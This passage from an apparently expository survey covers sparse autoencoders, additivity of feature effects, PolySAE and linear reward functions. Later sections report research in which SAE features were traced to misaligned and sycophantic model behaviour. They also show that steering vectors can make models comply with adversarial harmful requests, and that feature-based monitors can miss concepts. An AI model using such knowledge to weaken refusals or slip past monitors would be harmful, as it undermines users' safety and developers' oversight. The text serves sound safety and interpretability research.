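The linear representation hypothesis is the reason to expect such a dictionary to work. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) states it as the hypothesis that a model encodes many human-interpretable concepts as directions, and that an activation is a constant plus the sum of each concept's direction times its strength. The decoder uses the same formula, but the hypothesis is a claim about the model itself. The architecture makes the residual stream a sum of the layers' outputs, but doesn't guarantee that it is also a sum of concepts.

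A model probably needs to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be perpendicular and will interfere with each other. Researchers call this superposition. The interference does little harm if few concepts are present at once.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three concepts in two dimensions. Suppose the concepts have the three directions from the example above and true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two directions are opposites, so they nearly cancel, and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An encoder that subtracts nothing gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The decoder reproduces the activation exactly from these strengths, even though the second is a fifth of its true value and the third is 0 instead of 0.8.

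Concepts can also cancel each other out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes three whose directions sum to zero when all are equally active, so the activation is the same as for an empty input. In both examples the concepts add perfectly, but the activation alone doesn't determine which concepts produced it. Cui and colleagues prove that even the best SAE of a simplified kind generally fails to recover the true concepts unless they are extremely sparse, meaning that two are almost never present together.

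Some direct evidence supports the hypothesis. If an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular directions, a linear formula should be able to predict its squared length. Engels and colleagues found that such a formula predicted it almost perfectly in the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models they tested.

### Independent additivity

Nobody could learn to read a dictionary of 25,000 features if each of its roughly 312 million pairs had a meaning of its own. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, therefore argue that features must have a property they call independent additivity:

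explanation(z₁ + z₂ + ...) ≈ explanation(z₁) + explanation(z₂) + ...

Here each z is one active feature. Addition means adding vectors when the z's are activations, but for explanations in words it can mean putting the words together, so that "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" make "the big blue bouncy ball".

A linear decoder satisfies this because feature 7 contributes f₇d₇ whatever else is active. A somewhat richer decoder can satisfy it too. For example, Ayonrinde and colleagues allow features to form trees, in which "bird" can be active only if "animal" is, and a reader can still understand each tree separately.

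They also point out that independent additivity is a property of the decoder, whereas the linear representation hypothesis is about the model's own concepts. An SAE's decoder would still be additive if the model it was trained on combined its concepts in some other way. Independent additivity also covers only the reconstructed activation. The next section discusses whether the features' effects on the model's behaviour add up too.

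### The trouble with "Starbucks"

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) argue in *PolySAE* that a linear decoder can't represent "Starbucks" well by combining features for "star" and "coffee". Adding those two directions produces the same vector as for a passage that involves both a film star and a cup of coffee, so the dictionary needs a separate entry for "Starbucks" to tell them apart.

With that entry, the reconstruction can be excellent, but it doesn't show how the model composed the concept, because nothing in the new entry links it to coffee. A developer who monitors only the "coffee" feature may therefore miss the company altogether. Similarly, a monitor for explosives could miss a particular explosive if the dictionary stored it under its own entry.

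But the sparsity penalty can create a separate entry for a combination of concepts even when the model just adds them, so such an entry doesn't prove that the model combines them non-additively. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. Six entries can describe any coloured shape, but each coloured shape then activates two of them. With nine entries, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one, so the penalty favours the larger dictionary.

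Ayonrinde and colleagues work through the general case. Two concepts, A and B, have directions that add exactly when both are present. A dictionary can have two entries, or it can have three, for A alone, B alone and both together. Reconstruction is equally good either way. They suggest choosing the dictionary with the shorter description length, which is the number of bits needed to communicate which features are active. If A and B are each present 10% of the time, their formulas give:

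| | Independent (both present 1% of the time) | Usually together (both present 8% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Average active features, two entries | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average active features, three entries | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Description length, two entries | 0.94 bits | 0.94 bits |
| Description length, three entries | 0.95 bits | 0.69 bits |

A separate entry for "A and B" always scores better when we count active features, but it scores better on description length only if the two concepts occur together often enough.

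Some compound entries in real SAEs can be decomposed into sums of simpler parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first and found that an "Einstein" entry split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The same method could help find interactions, since whatever remains of the "Starbucks" direction after subtracting its best-fitting parts would be a candidate for one.

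If features simply accumulated, describing a shovel as yellow would add features without removing any. Bolik and colleagues found roughly this in artificial data when the dictionary was large enough. They then tested 200 nouns in small language models, adding up to five adjectives to each and checking which features were active at the noun. Adding adjectives switched off many of the noun's original features, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. This is a good reason not to treat a list of active features as a list of the concepts present. It is weaker evidence of interaction, because a separate entry for "yellow shovel" could replace the one for "shovel" even if the underlying vectors added perfectly.

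### PolySAE: adding products to the decoder

Koromilas and colleagues keep the ordinary encoder but let the decoder use products of strengths:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢfⱼBᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ fᵢfⱼfₖΓᵢⱼₖ.

Bᵢⱼ is a direction for a pair of features, and Γᵢⱼₖ is a direction for a triple. When "star" and "coffee" are both active, the decoder can add a third direction that neither feature would contribute alone. Training also sets λ₂ and λ₃. If both are zero, PolySAE is an ordinary SAE.

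Learning every pair separately would be impractical. The 16,384 features in their experiments form 134 million pairs, and a direction for each would take about 100 billion numbers in GPT-2 small. PolySAE instead condenses the strengths into 64 weighted sums, squares each sum, and multiplies the squares by 64 learned directions. Squaring a sum produces the necessary products:

(u₁f₁ + u₂f₂)² = u₁²f₁² + u₂²f₂² + 2u₁u₂f₁f₂.

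The triples work the same way, with cubes. All the pairs must share these 64 directions (128 in the larger models). This low-rank constraint limits the extra parameters to about 3% for GPT-2 small.

Only the last term of the square is an interaction. The other two each make a feature's contribution nonlinear in its own strength, even if no other feature is active. PolySAE's quadratic part therefore combines nonlinearity in single features with interaction between features, two problems that the discussion of attribution patching illustrated separately with x² + y² and xy.

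Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs in four language models, using three ways of enforcing sparsity. They measured reconstruction error and also ran a probing test. For each of six text-classification tasks, they took the single feature whose average strength differed most between the classes and predicted the labels from it. The F1 score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. These are averages over the three kinds of SAE:

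| Model | Error, ordinary SAE | Error, PolySAE | F1, ordinary SAE | F1, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 66.2 | 77.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 | 0.04 | 66.8 | 76.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 68.3 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.62 | 1.66 | 64.5 | 67.8 |

The average gain in F1 is about 8 points, though it is only 3 in Gemma, the largest model. Much of the extra information seems to be present in the ordinary SAEs too, spread over more features. When the classifier could use five features instead of one, PolySAE's average lead fell from 8.3 to 5.5 points, and one of the ordinary SAEs for Gemma went from slightly behind PolySAE to 7 points ahead of it.

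The products may not account for the whole gain either. Koromilas and colleagues required the lists of weights behind the 64 sums to be perpendicular to one another, and in GPT-2 small this alone raised F1 by 2.9 points.

They then looked at which pairs of features get large interaction weights. The weights had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features were active together, while the covariance of feature strengths in an ordinary SAE had a correlation of 0.82. The low correlation rules out the possibility that PolySAE merely learned which features appear together. But the contrast with 0.82 is less impressive than it looks, since covariance itself measures joint activity, and random weights would also have a correlation near zero.

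The evidence that the weights carry meaning comes more from the examples. Besides star × coffee, PolySAE paired "surgery" with "transgender" in text about gender reassignment, and "genetic" with "mod" in "genetically-modified". GPT-4o mini rated 70,000 pairs with non-negligible weights and scored 12% of them above 0.9 for matching the combined concept. Ratings of randomly chosen pairs would show how many of those high scores are due to chance.

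Koromilas and colleagues also tried steering, or adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding PolySAE's "Canada" and "oil" directions made GPT-2 small name the Keystone XL pipeline, while the corresponding directions from an ordinary SAE made it name the Trans Mountain pipeline. PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE on 21 of 27 such concepts. However, they added only the two single-feature directions and left out the product term, so the result suggests that PolySAE learns better individual directions and supports addition rather than the interaction terms.

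### What similar reconstruction error implies

PolySAE can do everything an ordinary SAE can, so if products were important for reconstructing activations, its error should have been lower. It was lower in three of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and higher in seven. The differences were small, and the language models worked almost equally well with either reconstruction in place of the original activation. For dictionaries of this size, a sum seems to be about as accurate as a sum with products, which is evidence for the additive view.

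But the result doesn't show that the model composes its concepts by addition. A linear decoder with 16,384 dictionary entries can store many compounds as single entries and reproduce them without representing how their parts combine. A better test would use combinations that are rare in the training text but have common parts, because the dictionary is unlikely to have entries for them. A clear advantage for PolySAE on these combinations would be hard to explain without interactions.

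A low reconstruction error also doesn't show that the dictionary has the right entries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them recovered only three. The fourth type recovered 99.9%, so an SAE can find the right features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) adds that if the strengths are wrong, any explanation that uses them is wrong, however good the reconstruction. The earlier example with three concepts in two dimensions is an extreme case of this, because its reconstruction error is zero.

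### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts don't fit a single direction even without interactions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations from Llama-3.1-8B for concepts such as days, years, temperatures and colours. The days of the week form a loop and the colours lie on a curved surface, shapes they call manifolds. Moving an activation from the "Wednesday" part of the loop towards the "Thursday" part changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape appears to affect what the model does.

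A loop spans two dimensions, but each SAE entry has only one. Suppose each day is a point on a circle of radius 1. Four directions (right, up, left and down) can reproduce every point exactly. The point halfway between right and up uses two of them at a strength of 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. An extra entry pointing in that diagonal direction would need a strength of only 1, which lowers the penalty. So the penalty that favoured an entry for "blue square" also favours many entries that each cover a small arc of the circle.

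Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle and found that adding entries kept lowering the loss until there were dozens. In the worst case, a single manifold could use up most of a dictionary. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million entries represented only 3 million distinct concepts because one very common manifold took up nearly all the other entries. The researchers don't know whether this happens in real models. When they varied the points' distance from the centre as well as their angle, extra entries soon stopped helping, so real manifolds may be much less of a problem.

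Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs preserved the shapes in Llama but spread them over more features than their dimensions required. Some of the features for calendar years responded to the final digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others responded to the decade. Someone who inspected only one of the final-digit features would see a detector for years ending in that digit and could easily miss that the model represents time continuously.

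This problem is different from interaction. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points, each on its own manifold. The contribution of "Wednesday" can follow a curve, but it doesn't depend on which colour is mentioned, so the model has the structure of a generalized additive model. "Starbucks" does involve interaction, because its extra direction depends on two concepts at once. Products in the decoder are a natural way to represent that, whereas the days need a group of entries that a reader interprets together.

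Statistics about which features are active can obscure this distinction. Entries that cover different parts of the week rarely fire together, so they have a strong negative dependence, which Bhalla and colleagues use to group them. This dependence shows that the entries are alternatives for describing one concept, not that the model combines Monday with Tuesday.

### Structure in the reconstruction error

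The usual error score can understate how much an SAE misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces this to a single direction that can account for much of the variance in a model's activations and that SAEs reproduce almost perfectly. If that direction accounts for 80% of the variance and the SAE leaves 5% of the total unexplained, nearly all of that 5% comes from the remaining 20%, so the SAE misses about 25% of the variance outside that direction.

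Engels and colleagues tested whether the missing part has any structure by fitting a linear formula that predicts the error vector from the original activation. The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. Random noise would not be predictable in this way. The SAEs seem to miss whole sets of directions, which a larger or better-trained dictionary might still learn, so the predictable part of the error is compatible with the additive view.

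The part they couldn't predict, which they call nonlinear error, is more worrying. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew with the number of active features held fixed. A slower and more accurate way of choosing the strengths reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a poor encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause. Similarly, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained only on clinical text left less error than general-purpose ones, but a larger fraction of it was nonlinear.

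Nonlinear error is the part of the error that a linear function of the activation can't predict. Interactions could cause it, but curved manifolds could also contribute.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tested for interactions more directly by using the features of an SAE trained on OpenLLaMA-3B to predict that SAE's error. The prediction used weighted sums of the feature strengths and products of pairs of strengths, and subtracting it reduced the error by 23.4%. The weighted sums made up 95.5% of the correction, so most of what this method recovered was additive structure that the original SAE had failed to learn.

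Claflin then trained the SAE and the correction together and measured how much the reconstruction distorted the model's next-word predictions. The weighted sums alone reduced the distortion by 50.9% compared with an ordinary SAE, and the products alone by 8.6%. Together they reduced it by 51.9%, just one percentage point more than the sums alone.

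## Whether the effects of sparse features add up in behaviour

A good reconstruction only shows that the features add up to the activation. Developers usually want to know what the model will do if they remove some features or strengthen others, and that depends on later layers. Those layers contain thresholds, limits and products, so effects that add up in the activation need not add up in the output.

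Suppose two features each add 1 to the same number in the activation, and a unit in a later layer reads that number:

| Features kept | Number in the activation | Unit that ignores the first 1 | Same unit, if something else already supplies 1 | Unit that can't go above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| second only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
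| Interaction | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The two features add exactly in the activation, but the first unit computes their AND and the last computes their OR. In the fourth column the unit is already past its threshold, so the effects add. The same two features can interact on one prompt and not on another, so how much they interact in a real model has to be measured.

### Keeping and removing sixteen features

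Ma and colleagues made that measurement in October 2026. For each prompt, they took the 16 most strongly active features at one layer and one position. They subtracted each feature's contribution with probability one half, then ran the rest of the model. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features gives exactly the original model.

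They fitted an additive function and a function with pair terms to some of these subsets and tested both on the rest. They repeated this for six behaviours in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, which makes 18 settings. The behaviours were repeating a name, matching a verb to its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, the indirect-object task and comparing numbers. The output was a logit or a difference between two logits.

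The additive fit did very well. Its median residual was between 1.5% and 8.2%, depending on the setting. These are the averages over all 18:

| | Additive fit | Fit with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the measured outputs | 0.9782 | 0.9959 |
| Subsets where the fit predicts the wrong direction of change | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Shortfall from choosing the subset predicted to be best, as a share of the range | 2.7% | 0.5% |

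Adding the pair terms improved the rank correlation in all 18 settings. Replacing the 120 pairs with 120 random triples gave worse rankings in every setting, so the improvement wasn't just due to the larger number of coefficients.

A value of 0.978 is probably good enough for ranking sets of features. The second row is more concerning, because a developer who removes some features to reduce a behaviour would sometimes increase it instead. Most of these mistakes probably involve small effects. Ma and colleagues also calculated how often the additive fit puts two subsets in the wrong order, counting large differences more heavily, and this error averaged only about 0.1%.

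As with AND and OR, the additive residual doesn't show whether the features are redundant or reinforce each other. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that, in a model of gene activity in single cells, removing two related features had less effect than their separate effects would predict for all 20 pairs. The median ratio of actual to predicted effect was 0.74. Nobody seems to have established that language models follow the same pattern.

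### Where the additive fit is weaker

The 18 settings use layers about two thirds to three quarters of the way through each model. Ma and colleagues also tested three of the behaviours at earlier layers, where the residual was between 11% and 28%. For copying in Mistral-7B, the residual fell from 17.7% at layer 8 to 2.0% at layer 24. We would expect this if interactions arise in the layers after a feature is removed, since removing it later leaves fewer such layers. Copying in Llama was an exception to this trend, with the residual rising from 20.0% at layer 8 to 25.6% at layer 27.

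Smaller changes were more additive. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each contribution instead of all of it, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. In a Taylor expansion, halving the changes halves each feature's linear effect but cuts the product of two changes to a quarter, which may explain the result. A developer can probably trust a sum of individual effects when slightly weakening a few features in a late layer, but has much less reason to when deleting many features early in the network.

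### Learned features and random blends

The late layers may be so nearly linear that any division of the activation would have looked additive. To check, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random blends of them. The blends had the same total and covered the same directions, and removing them at random disturbed the activation by the same amount on average as removing the original contributions.

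The features had a lower median residual than the blends in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the residual was 2.2% for features and 12.0% for blends. The gap was sometimes tiny. For number comparison in the same model, the residuals were 6.5% and 6.6%. Features also had a lower median residual at every other layer where Ma and colleagues compared the two.

One possible explanation is that later units often respond to one feature at a time. A term such as x² in the output is nonlinear in x but involves no interaction with other features. If x is written as the sum of two blends of features, p + q, the term becomes p² + 2pq + q², where 2pq is an interaction between the blends.

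Whatever the explanation, the result is good evidence for the additive view of SAEs. The rest of the model processes SAE features more separately than it processes random mixtures, so the features are more than a convenient way to rewrite an activation. But random mixtures are a weak baseline. Comparing SAE features with directions learned by another method would show how much of the advantage is specific to SAEs.

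### Steering with many features

The result for steering was much worse. Ma and colleagues took 16 features that other researchers had published as steering directions for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Each feature has a fixed strength and its own layer in Llama-3.1 8B, from layer 12 to layer 30. They measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions with each of 1,024 combinations of features, and used half of the combinations for fitting and half for testing.

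| | Additive fit | Fit with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the measured accuracy | 0.5874 | 0.7790 |
| Wrong order, weighted by size of difference | 14.4% | 6.1% |
| Variation left unexplained | 64% | 39% |

The last row includes fitting error, which grows with the number of coefficients. By the usual least-squares approximation, this error should account for only about two of the 64 percentage points for the additive function, which has 17 coefficients. It could account for about ten of the 39 points for the function with pairs, which has 137. Pairs may therefore explain more than the table suggests.

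The 64% that the additive fit left unexplained is a rough figure. A smaller run with 16 features gave 78%, and the share rose from 26% with six features to 79% with twenty. It also varied by subject, at 22% for engineering and 91% for physics.

Nobody has tested why steering was so much less additive than removal, and the two experiments differ in several ways. What follows is conjecture.

Measuring success by accuracy may be part of the reason. The removal experiments measured logits, which change smoothly. Accuracy changes only when a different option gets the highest logit, so two effects that are each too weak to change an answer may change it together. This AND interaction could occur even if the effects on the logits added perfectly. Repeating the accuracy experiment with the logit of the correct answer would show how much of the 64% comes from using accuracy as the measure.

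The features also act in sequence. Adding a direction at layer 12 changes the activation that the other fifteen directions are added to, and the output of every layer in between can change as a result. Steering may also produce activations that rarely occur in ordinary text, whereas removal only takes away contributions that were already there.

Chance could matter too, if steering has a small effect on accuracy and a few borderline questions account for most of the variation. Averaging over more questions should then reduce the unexplained variation. The fit with pairs left 56% unexplained in the average subject but only 39% over all the questions, while the additive fit left 63% and 64%. Much of the interaction between pairs therefore seems to be systematic.

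The evidence for small combinations is more encouraging. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, added two steering vectors at once in four models, for example to change the language of an answer and make it shorter. This generally worked when the vectors were nearly perpendicular and each was added at the layer where it worked best alone. Earlier studies had mixed results, including destructive interference when researchers summed several vectors into one.

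But success in that study meant that both effects were present and the answer was still relevant. Two effects can each lose a third of their strength and still be present. Ma and colleagues tried to predict the size of a joint effect, which is harder. Their features were also at separate layers, so separating features by layer isn't enough to make their effects add.

Even a single steering vector can be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats this as a sign of where the linear representation hypothesis fails, because concepts are entangled, context-dependent or nonlinear.

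### Reconstruction quality is a poor guide

SAE researchers often choose between dictionaries by their reconstruction error. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B on three behaviours, to see whether this error also predicts how well an additive fit works. They looked at how often the additive fit predicted the wrong direction of change on each prompt:

| Correlation of wrong directions with | Copying | Subject-verb agreement | Indirect object |
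|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Additive residual | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Better reconstruction did not mean fewer mistakes. The second row is less surprising than it looks, because Ma and colleagues calculated the residual and the mistakes from the same test subsets. Reconstruction error also had little chance to affect behaviour in this experiment, because the unreconstructed part of the activation stayed in place. If a developer replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, the error would affect behaviour directly. So reconstruction quality may be important for other purposes, but it can't replace a test of joint effects.

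### OpenAI's search for the features behind misaligned answers

Developers already use SAE features to look for the causes of bad behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) described a method they had tried at OpenAI. Their SAEs typically have about 2 million features. Removing each one in turn would take far too long, so they used a first-order estimate like the one in attribution patching, which needs only a gradient.

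They began with a model that gives both good and bad answers to the same prompts. For each feature, they estimated how much replacing its value with an average would change the probability of a bad answer. They did the same for a good answer to the same prompt and took the difference. They averaged these differences over many pairs of answers and kept the 100 features with the largest averages. As a separate check, they steered the model with each of the 100 features and had GPT-5 grade the resulting answers.

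The first case was a model that had become misaligned more broadly after developers fine-tuned it on inaccurate health information. Using 35 pairs of answers, the method found features linked to words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral". Steering against many of them made the model less misaligned, and steering toward many of them made a separate, well-behaved model more misaligned.

The second case was a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. There were 148 pairs of answers, and again many of the top features could steer models toward or away from the behaviour. In both cases, the method found more such features than an older approach, which selects the features whose activity differs most between a misaligned model and an aligned one.

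The same feature ranked first in both cases. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because it is most active on heated political argument and steering with it produced aggressive and extreme text. It was also the strongest tested feature for steering toward each behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

They caution that the estimate is good only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the feature's actual value and its average value. On the flat part of an S-shaped curve, the gradient is almost zero even when a large change would matter, so the estimate is poor. They suggest more accurate methods for such cases. Steering also gives some protection because it doesn't rely on the gradient, but it only tests features already selected using the estimate, so it can't recover one that was wrongly ranked near the bottom.

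### What steering with one feature at a time can show

The OpenAI method never adds up the scores of different features, so it doesn't require their effects to be additive. It relies on the weaker assumption that a feature that contributes to the behaviour has a noticeable effect by itself. This assumption seems reasonable for finding the main causes. The additive fits of Ma and colleagues predicted most of the variation in simple behaviours, which would be impossible if single features had no effects by themselves.

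Steering also gives direct evidence about the features it tests. If strengthening the provocative feature makes a well-behaved model misaligned, that feature is enough to produce misalignment, at least at that strength and in that model. If weakening a feature makes the misaligned model behave better, the feature was helping to sustain the misalignment.

A failure to steer is much weaker evidence than a success. Features may have backups, as attention heads do, so weakening only one of two responsible features might change little. Two other features might have no effect separately but cause harm together. Someone who checked a list of 100 features one at a time could miss either pair.

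The results for single features also don't predict the result of intervening on several at once. A rate of misaligned answers can't exceed 100%, so large increases must eventually stop adding up. Even a single feature's effect may not be stable. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) warns that even if a feature is active whenever a model copies text, removing it may affect different outputs on different prompts.

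The missing tests are feasible because the 20 most promising features form only 190 pairs. A developer could steer against each pair and compare the result with the sum of the two features' separate effects. It would also be worth suppressing the provocative feature first and then ranking the others again, as conditional co-ablation does for attention heads.

### When steering weakens refusals

Steering a model toward one trait can unintentionally change another. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models toward traits such as openness and self-awareness and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Each steering vector was the model's average activation with the trait minus its average activation without it.

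Compliance rose by up to 57 percentage points for some traits and fell by up to 50 for others. The changes were usually below 15 points for plain requests and much larger for adversarial ones, which are worded to get around refusals.

Li and colleagues suspected that the steering vectors overlapped with the model's refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Steering vectors for different traits changed compliance with one type of adversarial request by different amounts. The overlap explained at least 85% of this variation in five of the six models, but almost none of it in the smallest model.

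Li and colleagues then removed the overlapping part from each vector. In the five larger models, this typically shrank the side effects by only 15% to 25%, though they should have disappeared if the overlap had caused the whole problem. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have other refusal directions that the vectors still overlap with, or that later layers may recreate the removed part.

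Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, let an algorithm find a better direction to remove. It searched for one whose removal would restore refusals of harmful requests, while keeping the intended effect of steering and not causing refusals of harmless requests. The table shows how often three models complied with harmful requests, averaged over three traits and over plain and adversarial wordings:

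| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Steering, refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Steering, learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept 105%, 88% and 113% of the intended effect. The correction also worked for kinds of adversarial request that the algorithm hadn't been given, but refusals of harmless but borderline requests rose slightly, to as much as 3 points above the unsteered level.

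The separation is partial. When Li and Kasneci dropped the requirement to keep the intended effect, the algorithm destroyed that effect and gained little extra safety. The learned directions also differed between traits. Removing the average of three directions learned for other traits from the flattery vector reduced the increase in compliance from 10.6 to 4.7 points, while removing a direction learned for the flattery vector itself eliminated the increase.

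### Overlap or interaction?

These side effects can occur without any interaction inside the activation. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal exceeds 5. A plain harmful request produces a signal of 9, an adversarially worded one produces 6, and a steering vector that overlaps with the refusal direction subtracts 2 from both. The signals become 7 and 4, so the model still refuses the plain request but answers the adversarial one. The effects of steering and wording on the signal add exactly, but a developer who looks only at the answers sees a strong interaction between them.

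In Li and Kasneci's results for Qwen2.5-7B, steering raised compliance with plain requests from 2.4% to 3.0%, and with the most affected type of adversarial request from 28.8% to 52.9%. The second increase is 40 times as large in percentage points, but steering multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.3 for plain requests and 2.8 for adversarial ones. Using odds therefore removes much of the interaction between steering and request type, but not all of it, and the figure for plain requests is imprecise because so few succeeded. Whichever scale is right, a developer who tested the steered model only on plain requests would have missed most of the danger.

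Later layers could recreate the refusal component without an interaction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that removing one direction can weaken another in later layers even when the two are perpendicular. But a purely linear layer could do this by turning one direction partly into the other, and the effects would still add.

Overlap alone can't explain the results for Llama-3.1-8B. If steering only added to or subtracted from a refusal signal, reversing a vector that weakened refusals should have strengthened them, as roughly happened in the two Qwen models. In Llama, steering either toward or away from a trait could weaken refusals. For one type of adversarial request, compliance rose by 30 points in one direction and 24 in the other. This is clear evidence that the effect is nonlinear, but the nonlinearity may come from curvature in the effect of a single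 vector, as with x², rather than from an interaction.

The success of the learned correction shows that a safer vector with nearly the same intended effect exists near the original, which is useful in practice. It doesn't show that the original contained a separate harmful part, because removing a direction can also add a new effect. Take a vector (1, 0) whose first number is its effect on the trait and whose second is its effect on refusal. It has no effect on refusal, but removing its component along (1, −1) leaves (0.5, 0.5), which strengthens refusal. This could partly explain why the corrected vectors made both Qwen models comply less often than they did without steering.

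Apart from a rescaling of the corrected vector, Li and Kasneci report three of the four measurements needed to test whether the two parts interact. The missing measurement is steering with only the removed part. If the effects add, this should give a compliance rate of 35.0 − 15.7 + 24.5 = 43.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. A result far from that would be evidence of interaction, at least when effects are measured in percentage points.

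## A linear reward head and what its weights explain

Whether a model refuses a harmful request depends partly on what its training rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward, so someone has to define the reward in every situation. The traditional choice is a weighted sum:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + ... + wₖφₖ(s).

Here s is the situation, each φ is something the designer chose by hand to measure, and each w is a weight. Researchers call the φ's features, but unlike an SAE's features, they aren't learned from data.

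Abbeel and Ng use highway driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). One φ might record whether the car has just hit another car, and another whether it is in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted they could write down the right weights, so they proposed learning from an expert driver. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

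### The case for a weighted sum

Additivity makes it much easier to learn from an expert. A driver's expected reward is w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + ..., where each μ is the total of one φ over the drive. A car that matches the expert's totals earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for a way of driving that does this, so it doesn't need the true weights.

This also means that the weights such a method returns may produce an excellent driver and still be wrong about what the expert cares about. Ng and Russell (2000) point out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

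Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, still recommend weighted sums, partly because they are readable and make preferences easy to collect. Suppose a reward depends on a trip's duration and cost, and someone would accept ten more minutes to save five dollars. That answer rules out every pair of weights for which ten minutes matter more than five dollars. Shi and Knox choose each question to roughly halve the remaining possibilities, so the number of questions they need grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also repeat Ng and Russell's argument that a weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks, because each feature φ can be any function of the situation, including a highly nonlinear one.

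### A missing product

Suppose the true reward for a car is

2 × fast − 1 × pedestrians − 5 × (fast and pedestrians),

where "fast" is 1 at high speed and "pedestrians" is 1 when people are nearby. Speed is good on an empty road and bad near people. A designer who measures only the first two quantities has to give speed a single weight. If pedestrians are nearby 10% of the time and the car drives fast half the time in either case, the best additive fit is 0.25 + 1.5 × fast − 3.5 × pedestrians:

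| | True reward | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, no pedestrians | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fast, no pedestrians | 2 | 1.75 |
| Slow, pedestrians nearby | −1 | −3.25 |
| Fast, pedestrians nearby | −4 | −1.75 |

The fit explains 75% of the variation, but a car that maximises the fitted reward will speed past pedestrians. The errors are largest in the rarest situations.

Matching the expert's totals doesn't help either. A careful driver and a reckless one can both drive fast half the time and meet pedestrians a tenth of the time, while only the reckless one does both at once. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that when rewards aren't exactly additive in the chosen features, their algorithm falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest residual in any situation. Here that residual is 2.25, more than the fitted effect of speed, so the bound is too loose to rule out this failure.

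Measuring "fast and pedestrians" as a third feature fixes this. With weights of 2, −1 and −5, the weighted sum is exactly right, and the two drivers no longer have the same totals. The weights are somewhat harder to interpret, since the weight of 2 now describes the effect of speed only when the road is empty.

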